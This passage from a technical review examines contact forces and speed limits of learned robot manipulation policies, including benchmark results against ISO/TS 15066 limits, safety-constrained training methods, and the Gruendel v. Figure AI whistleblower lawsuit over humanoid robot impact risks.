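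But the software slows the arm only for contacts it predicts. It uses a geometric model of the table and the robot's other hand, and a wrist-camera network trained to recognize when a hand is about to touch an object. In a handover between the robot's own two hands, the gripper peaked at almost 0.5 m/s in free space. The researchers stopped that run before the robot placed the part in a raised container, because neither method would have slowed the arm there. The software could also fail to predict contact with a bystander's forearm. At 0.5 m/s, an arm as heavy as the Franka would exert more than 300 N on a trapped hand.

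Training can reward speed directly. In Yuan's method, the network that picks the multiplier $v$ receives the reward

$$r = \alpha\, v^{\beta} + r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and developers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set how much speed is worth. The network learned to run at twice normal speed while grasping a tea bag's tag and at four times normal speed while throwing the bag away. The reward has no term for force, so the network learns to slow down only where haste would cost it the task. Bumping someone's arm on the way to the bin costs nothing if the tea bag still lands in it.

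Some settings change the motion in less obvious ways. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which describes a VLA model that improves through reinforcement learning, discusses a guidance weight that developers can adjust at run time. A high weight can push the model toward the most extreme actions in its range, which the paper calls aggressive behaviour.

### When something blocks the arm halfway through a chunk

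During unexpected contact, the gap between the arm's target and its actual position can grow quickly, and the force grows with it, because the remaining targets in the chunk keep moving. Shirasaka's robot executes 16 steps at 30 steps a second before it requests a new chunk from the policy, so at normal speed it follows old targets for about 0.53 seconds. Suppose an arm on that schedule has just begun a chunk and is moving at 0.25 m/s when a hand pinned against a shelf stops it. By the time the robot requests a new chunk, the target is 13 cm beyond the hand. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm then presses with 133 N. With 3,000 N/m, it passes 140 N after 0.19 seconds and would reach 400 N if no torque limit or protective stop intervened.

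A new chunk may not release the hand. The policy needs time to compute it, and some systems, including the one in *SAIL*, continue with the old chunk in the meantime. Shirasaka's software then starts the new chunk from the last commanded position to keep the motion smooth. If the arm is 13 cm short of that position, the new chunk starts with the same 13 cm gap.

The policy may also fail to detect contact. The gripper can hide the contact from the camera, and a policy that receives only the arm's actual position can't distinguish an arm that has arrived from one that is stuck. In one of Xu's tasks, the plug covered the socket during insertion. A policy given only actual positions often started pushing hard while the plug was still against the faceplate, and it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts. When the researchers also gave it the commanded positions for comparison, it succeeded in 16.

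Some controllers limit the steady force by limiting the gap between the arm's target position and its actual position. In Li's simulated arm, each command can specify at most 5 cm of movement along an axis. If the controller measures that movement from the arm's actual position, the gap stays within 5 cm and the steady force along the axis stays at or below 50 N for a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, or 150 N for 3,000 N/m. If it measures the movement from the previous target, the gap can keep growing.

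### One approved step, many possible motions

Suppose a robot proposes the step "place the box on the shelf" and a person approves it. The arm could approach from the left or the right, quickly or slowly, and it could set the box down softly or push it against the back wall. All of these motions carry out the step, so approving it doesn't determine which one the robot will use.

The table compares two ways a Franka arm could execute this step while someone's hand is resting on the shelf and cannot move away. The first peak is calculated with the two-mass formula and leaves out the weight of the box, which would make both impacts harder.

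| | Normal pace, 1,000 N/m | 3.2 times the pace, 3,000 N/m | Limit for a clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step the person approved | Place the box on the shelf | Place the box on the shelf | |
| Speed at contact | 0.15 m/s | 0.48 m/s | |
| First force peak | 97 N | 310 N | 280 N |
| Steady force with the target 5 cm beyond the hand | 50 N | 150 N | 140 N |

One execution stays within both limits and the other exceeds both, but the reviewer would read the same sentence in each case and could not tell them apart. To do so, the reviewer would need to know the playback rate, the controller's stiffness, the gripper's preset force and an action chunk that the policy has not yet computed.

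A reviewer who has watched the robot for weeks has some useful knowledge of how it moves, but that knowledge becomes unreliable when the settings change. Faster playback needs no retraining, so a software update could make the robot 50% faster overnight without changing a word of its plans. The reviewer also learns little from ordinary runs about how hard the arm pushes when something blocks it, because that rarely happens.

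A simulated preview would help the reviewer more, because an animation with accurate timing would show the speed, though not the force. With a learned policy, however, the preview shows only one possible motion. The action chunks the robot actually executes depend on later camera images and often on random noise, and the simulation would also have to place the person's hand correctly.

### Could a plan include limits on speed and force?

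A plan could specify speed and force, as in "place the box on the shelf, at no more than 0.2 m/s and 60 N". The timed waypoints in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* already come close to this for speed, and some new policies output forces. *Opt2VLA* (2026) describes a VLA model for humanoids that predicts contact forces along with its motion goals, and a separate controller tries to achieve both. In *Wrench-ACT* (2026), the policy outputs only a wrench, meaning a force and a torque, about 50 times a second, and the robot's built-in force control applies it.

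These outputs are targets, not the maximums that a safety limit requires. A controller that aims for 30 N between the gripper and a box does not limit the force between the robot's elbow and a passer-by. Commanding force also makes speed harder to control, because an arm that pushes with a constant force accelerates if nothing resists it. *Wrench-ACT* addresses this by subtracting a damping force proportional to the arm's speed. In free space, the arm then settles at a speed equal to the commanded force divided by the damping constant, so a command of 10 N with a damping of 50 N·s/m would give 0.2 m/s. This is a sensible design, but a policy that commands 100 N would still produce 100 N in contact, or 2 m/s in free space.

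It is also unclear how a reviewer would judge the numbers. A limit of 60 N is acceptable for a broad contact with the hand but far too high if the robot is holding a screwdriver, for which the earlier calculation allowed 11 N. To check a limit, a reviewer needs the body region, the contact area and the robot's effective mass, and a person at home cannot work these out from a plan. The system would have to calculate the limits itself, and the person would have to trust them.

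The interface between policy and controller would also have to change. Pei proposes that the two should exchange at least the targets' units and reference frames, the chunk length, the update rate and the delay. Pei includes force only at the next stage, among the results to record after the robot has moved, and notes that target contact states are not a standard output of VLA models.

Most importantly, a component beneath the policy has to enforce the force and speed limits. It must cap the arm's speed before contact, limit its force afterwards, and override any command that would break either limit. The planner can't do this because it finishes before the arm moves, and the policy is too slow. In Zhang's system, the policy issues a chunk of actions about three times a second, but the force on a head that is free to move peaks about 9 milliseconds after first contact. For the limits to count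 as protection under the standard, the component enforcing them would have to be a safety function with a stated performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL).

A robot with such a component would respect the limits even if nobody read the plan. The reviewer could then concentrate on what can be judged from a plan, such as whether the robot should lift a full kettle over a table where a child is sitting.

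## What contact forces have been measured, and can training reduce them?

Researchers have recorded contact forces for more than two dozen learned policies, mostly in simulation and against objects rather than people. In these simulations, policies that complete their tasks often exceed the standard's force limit for a trapped hand. Softer control and further training can reduce the number of violations, but none of these experiments shows that a VLA model's hardest contact would stay under the limit for a body region.

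### Three VLA models under a 30 N limit

Zhang and colleagues built CompliantVLA-adaptor to make VLA models yield on contact, and they compared three models with and without it. They tested RDT-1B on two simulated tasks, inserting a peg and plugging in a charger. They tested π0 and OpenVLA-OFT on six tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a Franka arm. The six included opening and closing drawers, pushing a plate and putting a mug in a microwave. A simulated wrist sensor measured the force, and a trial ended in failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row.

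Under this rule, the unmodified models' best result on any task was 54% success, and on some tasks the models never succeeded. Excessive force often ended the trial when RDT-1B plugged in the charger, when π0 and OpenVLA-OFT handled drawers, and when OpenVLA-OFT pushed the plate. With the adaptor, average success across tasks rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the best result rose to 76%. Seven of the eight tasks improved. The largest relative gains came in tasks with mechanical constraints, such as drawers, while simple pick-and-place tasks gained less.

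On average, more than four in five trials still failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to small misalignments and slips rather than excessive force. They describe fewer force violations but give no violation rate in the text, so it is hard to tell how much gentler the contact became.

The adaptor changes how stiffly the arm follows the VLA model's position commands, but not the commands themselves. About once a second, a separate vision-language model receives the camera images, the instruction and the force readings. It classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating, and proposes a stiffness for each of three directions. The stiffness is highest in free motion and lowest in contact. It is also lower along the direction of motion than across it, so the arm can give way when it meets resistance but stays aligned.

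One update a second is far too slow for a collision. The low-level controller therefore reads the force 1,000 times a second and scales the proposed stiffness down when the force exceeds a threshold:

$$K = \alpha\,K_{\text{VLM}}, \qquad 0.2 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $K_{\text{VLM}}$ is the stiffness proposed by the vision-language model, and $\alpha$ is the scaling factor. When $\alpha$ is at its minimum of 0.2, the arm is five times softer than proposed. If the proposed stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the target lies 5 cm beyond an obstacle, the steady force drops from 50 to 10 N. However, the force has no fixed upper limit, because $\alpha$ can't fall any further. If the target were 20 cm beyond the obstacle, the arm would press with 40 N even at its softest. Softening the arm after contact also does little to reduce the first force peak.

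Zhang and colleagues also tried the adaptor on a real Franka arm, using a π0.5 model they had fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. The robot's stiffness was 400 to 600 N/m when wiping a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 N/m when pushing a 3 kg box. The forces stayed within the limits the researchers had set. They describe no real-robot runs without the adaptor, so these trials don't show how much it lowered the force.

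The 30 N limit is well below the 65 N that the standard allows on the face and the 140 N it allows on a clamped hand, but the rule could still miss contacts that break the standard. On the most sensitive point of the hand, 30 N exceeds the pressure limit if the contact area is smaller than about 0.16 cm². Requiring three high readings in a row filters out sensor noise, but it can also filter out the first peak of a collision, which is very short. A sensor at the wrist also does not register a blow from the robot's elbow.

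### Successful runs that press too hard

Policies often exceed even the 140 N limit while completing their tasks. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) recorded the force of every contact on the robot during a LIBERO task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. Most of these successful runs exceeded 140 N, always while a robot finger was pressing the stove button.

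Many of the excesses were brief, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit added a second test. The force had to stay below 280 N, and any rise above 140 N had to fall back below that level within half a second. This matches the rule described earlier for a gripper that comes down on a hand and pins it.

| Successful runs | OpenVLA-OFT (49 runs) | π0.5 (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded 140 N at any time | 42 | 47 |
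| Failed the second test | 15 | 12 |
| Failed it by pressing too long above 140 N | 14 | 9 |
| Failed it only by a spike above 280 N | 1 | 3 |

About two thirds of the runs that failed the first test pass the second. Most of the runs that still fail are long presses, which would be more dangerous for someone whose hand was trapped.

High contact forces also occur in tasks other than the stove button. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies over 22,500 simulated runs from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. Contact force exceeded 200 N in 12.2% of the LIBERO runs and 40.3% of the RoboCasa-365 runs. The paper uses 200 N as a stand-in for the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but it is not the limit for any body region. It is above the clamping limit for most regions, including the hand, and below the impact limit for every region except the head.

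Success rate is a poor predictor of contact force. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT struggled under the 30 N rule on a selection of LIBERO's contact tasks, but without a force limit they succeeded in 94% and 98% of LIBERO runs. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5 (82% against 42%), yet it exceeded 200 N slightly more often (38% against 34%). The choice of policy still affects force. On LIBERO's longest tasks, one version of π0 exceeded 200 N in 51.5% of runs, while the other 17 policies did so in 13% to 26.5%.

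Fan and colleagues also checked for other violations, such as knocking nearby objects or tilting a held cup. They found at least one violation in 22% of successful runs and 58% of failed ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 66 simulated scenarios, similarly finds that weaker models fail more dangerously. A robot that is failing at its task may therefore be more dangerous to stand beside than its successful runs suggest.

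The results depend heavily on the force limit. The table shows the share of runs with no violations of any kind under three force limits, with all other rules unchanged.

| Force limit | LIBERO runs without a violation | RoboCasa-365 runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The 140 N limit for a clamped hand would fall between the first two rows. In a typical LIBERO run that broke the force limit, the longest excess lasted one control step (50 milliseconds), compared with about 200 milliseconds in the kitchen tasks. When Fan and colleagues counted only excesses of at least two steps, 64% of the LIBERO force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones no longer counted.

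Damage to objects is harder to score because there is no equivalent of the body-region table for cups and plates. One attempt, OopsieVerse by Fan and colleagues, converts simulated contact forces into damage and gives each object a health score from 0 to 100. A run counts as safe only if every object stays above 95. The developers had to set the damage parameters for each object by hand, so the method can't score an unfamiliar object until someone sets its parameters.

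### Would the same forces reach a person?

Simulated contact forces are rough estimates. Fan and colleagues warn that their physics engine smooths out brief, high impacts and that the size of a recorded force depends partly on the engine. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took only one reading per action, or every 50 milliseconds, so they could miss the first peak of a collision.

There is also an error in the other direction, because a hand is softer than a stove and the same blow would produce a lower peak force on the hand.

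Force measurements from long presses probably predict the force on a person better than those from spikes, because the steady force of a stopped arm hardly depends on what it is pressing. If someone's hand were covering the stove button, the robot's finger would stop earlier, by the thickness of the hand, and could be farther from its target. Unless the policy changed its commands in response, the arm would press about as hard as it did on the button, or harder. The 23 long presses in the stove task are therefore more worrying than the larger number of short excesses.

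He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, came closer to measuring force on a person. They simulated a robot helping to bathe someone who is lying on a nursing bed, with soft tissue that deforms and joints that move when pushed. To make the tissue realistic, they pushed a real Franka arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, recorded the force at each depth, and adjusted the simulation to match. (The simulated upper arm reuses the forearm's settings.)

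To set their force limits, He and colleagues took the pinching thresholds of Behrens and colleagues, at which pain begins, and multiplied them by 0.35 to leave a margin. The thresholds are 100 N for the muscles of the forearm and upper arm and 60 N for the abdomen, so the limits are 35 N and 21 N. The team then ran three controllers 140 times each on tasks such as touching the forearm or scrubbing the abdomen.

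| Controller | Task success | Success on the right body part and within the force limit | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing among scripted motions | 72.9% | 56.4% | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser, which plans paths from maps made by language and vision-language models | 27.9% | 27.9% | 1.5 N |
| π0.5, with no training for this setting | 0.7% | 0% | 15.4 N |

The π0.5 result provides very little evidence about force because the robot never touched the body part it was asked to touch. It made no contact in 106 runs and touched the wrong part in 30, so its median force comes entirely from accidental contacts. A version trained on bathing might succeed far more often and press harder or softer.

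The other two controllers, a scripted one and VoxPoser, are not VLA models. The scripted controller's safe success rate rises from 56.4% to 72.1% when the full pain thresholds replace the reduced limits, and only one of its 102 successful runs exceeded those thresholds. VoxPoser stayed well within every limit, partly because it often pushed too weakly to scrub or move the arm.

The manikin served only to calibrate the simulation, and none of the three controllers was tested on it. None of these studies measured a VLA model's contact forces with a physical device built to represent human tissue.

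### Policies that sense, predict or limit force

A policy that receives force or touch readings can in principle detect a trapped hand that its cameras cannot see. Pei describes a growing class of VLA models that take touch as an input, often along with force. But touch sensors differ in type and layout, and Pei finds little evidence that what a model learns with one sensor transfers to another. A developer who changes the robot's fingertips may therefore have to collect new data.

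Zhang and colleagues point out that TA-VLA, an earlier torque-aware model, predicts torque but does not use force feedback to adjust the arm's behavior. Such a model has no way to correct how hard the arm pushes when its prediction is wrong.

*Opt2VLA*, the humanoid model that predicts contact forces along with its motion goals, has some of the better physical measurements. The evaluation used a force plate for wiping a surface and a force sensor for pushing and lifting boxes, with 30 trials of each task. The policy did not receive these readings, so they are an independent check on whether the robot produced the intended force. However, the analysis covers only sustained contact and leaves out the first touch, and a person's hand would be exposed to both.

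Developers can also build a force limit into training. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) trains a humanoid's upper body to be compliant when it touches people and objects. The force driving the arm acts like a spring's, as in impedance control, but only up to a cap. The cap changes every five seconds during training, and the network receives the current value as an input, so it learns to adjust its behavior to the cap. An operator could then choose a lower cap for a frail person.

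*GentleHumanoid* compares these caps with the standard's pressure limits. A force of 15 N over 0.25 cm² gives 60 N/cm², half the 120 N/cm² limit for the most sensitive point on the chest. This leaves a reasonable margin for the robot's hand or forearm, which usually touches over a much larger area. If the robot held something with a narrow tip, though, 15 N would exceed the chest limit over any area smaller than 0.125 cm².

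*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) uses a reward rather than a cap to control contact force. One network trains with a simulated partner whose body pushes back when touched. It earns reward for keeping contact forces within a comfortable range and loses reward when parts of the robot that should not touch the partner press against the partner's body. A second network, which runs on the robot, learns to imitate the first. It receives no force reward of its own, so its gentleness depends on how accurately it imitates the first network.

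Both methods rightly address contact force, which most training for manipulation ignores. But a cap or reward during training only shapes what the network tends to do. If the real robot is in a situation unlike those in the simulation, the network can still command a motion that presses harder than it did in training.

### What the 83.6% safety improvement counts

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to train a VLA model for safety, reports a much larger gain than any of the force studies. Training reduced a cumulative measure of safety violations by 83.58% and slightly improved task success, but that measure is not based on contact force.

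They used constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

$r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost, $b$ is the budget, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. During training, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ while the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the cost of a policy trained only for success.

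The policy incurs a cost of 1 each time it breaks one of five rules:

- it collides with something or gets stuck in a tight corner;
- it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see;
- it disturbs fragile items near the object it is handling;
- it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- it touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

The table shows the average cost per run on the three simulated tasks. The middle column is for a simpler method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation.

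| Task | Trained for success only | Simple penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 4.76 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 7.50 | 0.37 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.36 | 18.19 | 8.08 |
| Sum | 62.80 | 30.44 | 10.31 |

The sum fell from 62.80 to 10.31, and the third task accounts for about two thirds of that fall. The improvement over the simple penalty is 66%. These gains are still large, and the worst runs improved along with the average. When the researchers gave the robot instructions it could not complete, the policy trained only for success had an average cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA.

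Even so, the trained robot broke a rule about eight times per run when it had to find an object and pick it up. A light brush against a door and a blow hard enough to break it count equally, as one violation each. None of the rules concerns people. The policy also chooses from 20 fixed moves, such as driving forward 20 cm or moving the arm by 2 or 10 cm, so it does not directly control its speed. The researchers later ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they do not report contact forces. The 83.58% figure is good evidence that training can make a robot less clumsy, but it does not show whether a contact would stay below 140 N.

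Newer work reduces similar costs further. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a cost 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's across five benchmarks. It learns to estimate which situations the robot can still recover from, and switches from the task to recovery when the robot nears an unsafe one. Its safety labels come from a vision-language model that scores images against a written rubric. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy on collision risks estimated by a model that predicts future video. Neither method requires labelling every violation by hand, but images are a poor guide to force because a gripper pressing on a hand looks much the same at 50 N as at 150 N.

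Developers could use force as the cost, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to every moment above 140 N. But the constraint would still apply to the average over many runs, so a policy could meet it while occasionally pressing with 400 N. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty to trade against other goals and has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot is running. Constrained training weakens the first objection, because it adjusts the penalty until the average cost is within the limit, but it doesn't address the second.

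Fan and colleagues used a different kind of training, based on labels from their own benchmark. They collected 1,600 runs of π0.5 and formed 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same state and succeeded, but only one was free of violations. They then trained the model to prefer the safer run. On new starting states, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

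Gentler contact probably explains little of that improvement. On the same group of tasks in the main benchmark, π0.5 exceeded 200 N in only 1% of runs but pushed a nearby object more than 5 mm out of place in 23.5%. The training therefore had hardly any excessive force to remove. Testing the same method on the stove task could be more informative, because nearly every successful run there exceeds 140 N, but the method needs some gentle successes to learn from.

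### Turning the standard into test criteria

Testing against ISO/TS 15066 is difficult partly because researchers have to decide which parts of it to test. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived three criteria from the standard that software can check at every step of a robot's motion. While the robot holds a dangerous tool, its gripper must stay more than a set distance from any person. The gripper and the objects around it must stay below set speeds. The robot must not touch any object on a forbidden list.

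These criteria are easy to compute, but none of them limits force. The distance threshold is fixed, whereas the standard's separation distance grows with the robot's speed and stopping time. Huang and colleagues limit speed because fast motion could shake the arm or make it drop something, while the standard calculates its speed limit from the force that a body part can take. An engineer could replace their speed threshold with one from the standard's formula, but would also have to check the speed of the elbow and forearm. The contact criterion records only whether the robot touched something, so it cannot distinguish permitted contact from crushing.

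A more suitable test would track the force over time. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose defining safety by limits on the size of the force, how quickly it rises and its total effect over time, with limits that vary by region or phase of contact. A test for contact with a person would also need the contact area, which a wrist sensor cannot measure.

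The results would also have to include the highest force in each run. An average success rate or a median force can improve while the rare hard contacts that the limits are meant to prevent stay the same. A small number of trials can also miss these contacts. If a robot stays under the limit in all of 50 trials, its true violation rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. For a robot that hands over 20 objects a day, that would be about one violation a day.

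The survey also reports a shortage of data on contact failures and near misses. Developers mostly record successful demonstrations, so a policy's training data may include thousands of examples of cups being placed correctly and none of a gripper closing on someone's fingers.

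## What do reported incidents show about impact and crushing risks?

Near misses with robots could supply some of the missing data. A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure alleges two, and also alleges that one of its robots hit hard enough in tests to fracture a skull. Figure denies the allegations, which have not gone to trial. Even if they are all true, they don't show whether a learned policy was responsible.

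### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the suit on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had joined the company in October 2024. In passages of the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he alleges that Figure then had no formal safety procedures, no process for assessing its robots' risks and no system for reporting incidents.

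In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and generated force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and told the chief engineer that Figure should immediately move staff away from the robots.

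In the first near miss, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it. The blow left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door, according to the complaint. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported three-quarters of an inch, crediting Futurism, but the complaint is the better source. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the filing, describes the second near miss, in which a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

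Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He says Figure abandoned an effort to certify its emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, about five weeks after giving him a raise and a good review. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had fired him for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

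*Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 6 December 2026) reports that none of the claims has been tested at trial. News coverage up to that date mentions no counterclaim, settlement or ruling, though the court file may contain filings that reporters did not cover.

A trial might not establish how dangerous the robot was, because the case is about the dismissal. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that one of the California laws at issue protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force estimates were wrong. Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for poor work, whether or not the estimates were accurate. Another law presumes retaliation when an employee is dismissed within 90 days of a complaint, but the employer can rebut this.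 A trial could still make the test data public, which a settlement probably would not.

### What was measured, and what is unknown

Only one of the four main allegations about force or near misses rests on a force measurement.

| Allegation | Basis | What press accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Force was twenty times the pain threshold | Impact test | Force in newtons, speed, body region, whether the target could move, type of controller |
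| Force was more than twice what fractures a skull | Gruendel's calculation | Fracture force assumed, contact area |
| Robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee | Gash in the door | Force, task, type of controller |
| Robot nearly kicked a person in the head | Gruendel's account | Speed, task, type of controller |

The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pain threshold Gruendel used. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter written by a chatbot, links the figure to ISO 15066, but the passage that Gizmodo quotes doesn't mention a standard. Even if he used the limits in ISO/TS 15066, the force depends on the body region. Twenty times the limit is 1,300 N for the face, 2,600 N for the forehead, and 5,600 N for a brief blow to the chest or hand.

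If the force was twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the fracture force, then the fracture force must be less than ten times the pain threshold, or below 1,300 N using the forehead limit of 130 N. This seems too low for an adult's forehead, which has typically withstood several thousand newtons in cadaver tests. Gruendel may have used the threshold for another body region, compared pressures instead of forces, or assumed a blow to a weaker part of the skull.

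The measured force also depends on whether the target can move. In the two-mass model, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg produces about 1.3 times as much force on a fixed target as on a head that is free to move. If Gruendel's sensor was fixed and he made no correction, his "more than twice" the fracture force would fall to more than about 1.5 times for a free head.

The stiffness of the sensor could matter more. In the same model, peak force rises with the square root of stiffness, so a sensor four times as stiff as a head would double the reading. Correcting for that alone could reduce a force of twice the fracture level to roughly the fracture level. (The model is only a rough guide here, because its stiffness values describe the body at loads near the pain limits, far below those that break bone.)

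These uncertainties affect the skull-fracture claim more than the general warning. Even if the test overstated the force by a factor of four, the robot would still have hit with a force five times the pain threshold.

The gash in the refrigerator is weaker evidence of high force than it sounds, because a refrigerator door is usually a thin metal sheet over foam, and the depth of a gash depends on the shape of whatever hits it. If the door resisted with an average force of 1,000 N, making a gash 6 mm deep would take about 6 joules. The Franka arm in the earlier calculations carries almost as much energy at 1.4 m/s. The punch matters mainly because the robot moved violently beside a person, and nobody seems to have intended the movement.

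### What a robot can do and what its policy does

A high-speed impact test measures how much force a robot can exert. It doesn't measure how hard the robot hits things in ordinary use, because a learned policy may never command the speed used in the test.

For example, suppose the Figure 02 produced 2,600 N on a head at 5 m/s. The two-mass model then predicts 260 N at 0.5 m/s, a speed within the range that human operators commanded in the demonstrations Li and colleagues analysed. This force is twice the limit for the forehead but a tenth of the force in the test. A policy trained on slow demonstrations could therefore regularly exceed the safety limits with forces far below those needed to fracture a skull.

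Measuring a policy's contact forces in use requires force records from many hours of normal work. Futurism reports that Figure 02 robots completed an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant and, by Figure's account, contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. The number of cars doesn't measure contact forces. Months without an injury would also be weak evidence about those forces if people stayed out of the robots' reach.

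If engineers cannot rule out a malfunction that sends a sudden full-speed command, they have to plan for the greatest force the robot can produce, even if it normally uses much less. Gruendel's advice to move staff away from the robots therefore made sense whichever software was running. An emergency stop would have been less help against a punch, because someone would have had to notice the malfunction and press the button before the robot struck.

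The test results also apply only to the robot tested. Figure introduced the Figure 03 in October 2025 with soft coverings, and padding can change the force of an impact considerably. Repeating the tests on the older model would now be difficult because Figure melted down most of its remaining Figure 02 robots in September 2026, saying this would protect details of its hardware.

### Was a learned policy in control?

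It is unclear whether a learned policy caused the punch. Figure's robots run the company's VLA model, Helix, but they can also follow a script or a remote operator, and a faulty sensor or motor controller can produce a violent movement in any of these cases. The quoted part of the complaint gives no cause except that the robot "malfunctioned". The strikes in the impact tests seem more likely to have been scripted than learned, because engineers usually want to repeat the same motion, but this is a guess.

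Incident databases can make the cause seem more certain than it is. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that classifies the case partly on the grounds that AI controls the robots. That is a fair description of the product, but it doesn't establish what was moving the arm when it hit the refrigerator, so a researcher couldn't count the entry as a failure of a learned policy without assuming the cause.

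### A crushed finger

An older accident is a better example of crushing than the main allegations against Figure, none of which involves it. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Adults took several seconds to free him. Someone could have pressed a stop button in that time, but stopping the robot would have helped only if the gripper also let go. Chess officials told Russian media that the boy had reached in before the robot finished its move.

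The robot was probably scripted, since it only had to move pieces between known squares. This kind of accident can happen without a learned policy, because a gripper with a preset force closes on a finger just as it does on a chess piece.

The officials' explanation also shows that safety can depend heavily on people knowing when to keep their hands away. A chess player can learn to wait for the robot's turn to end, but a robot tidying a kitchen doesn't take turns with people, who may reach for a cup at any moment.

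Speed matters less in a crushing accident than in an impact, because the force can continue after the robot has stopped moving. Gruendel's impact test therefore provides little information about how hard the Figure 02 could squeeze. The robot can carry up to 25 kg (about 245 N), more than the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. However, carrying a load on hooked fingers is different from pinching with them, so the grip would need a separate test.

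### What an incident report would have to record

Testing can start from two protocols published by COVR, a European project on the safety of collaborative robots. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* covers impacts, and *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021) covers grippers that clamp or squeeze a body part. Both compare measured force and pressure with the limits for each body region, and include stiffness values for the human body and a report form.

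An accident report would need to state which body part was touched, the area and shape of the object that touched it, whether the person could move away, and how long the contact lasted. Without these details, an engineer could not repeat the contact on a measuring device or compare it with the safety limits.

To find the cause, investigators would also need a record of what the robot was doing:

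- whether a learned policy, a script or a remote operator was in control, and which software version was running;
- the instruction, the camera images and every action chunk the policy issued;
- the commanded and actual joint positions, speeds and motor torques;
- the controller's stiffness, the playback speed and the gripper's preset force;
- the state of each safety function, and when it triggered.

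The most useful comparison is between the arm's commanded and actual positions, which could distinguish between several explanations for the refrigerator punch.

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A learned policy sent targets into the door, and the arm followed them | Bad output from the policy, or misleading camera or sensor data |
| A script or remote operator sent targets into the door | Programming or operator error |
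| The targets stayed clear of the door, but the arm did not | Fault in the motor controller, a joint sensor or the hardware |
| The robot continued an old chunk after its surroundings changed | Slow reaction to new observations |

If the policy generates its motion from random noise, the developer also has to save the noise so that investigators can reproduce the movement. The recording rate matters too, because the first force peak can come about 9 milliseconds after contact. A log with 1,000 readings a second would include several readings before that peak.

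Figure's newer software makes this harder because its bottom layer is also a neural network. That network could produce a bad command, causing an arm to miss the targets set by the layer above even if the motors worked correctly. Investigators would need the outputs of every layer to tell a bad command from a motor fault.

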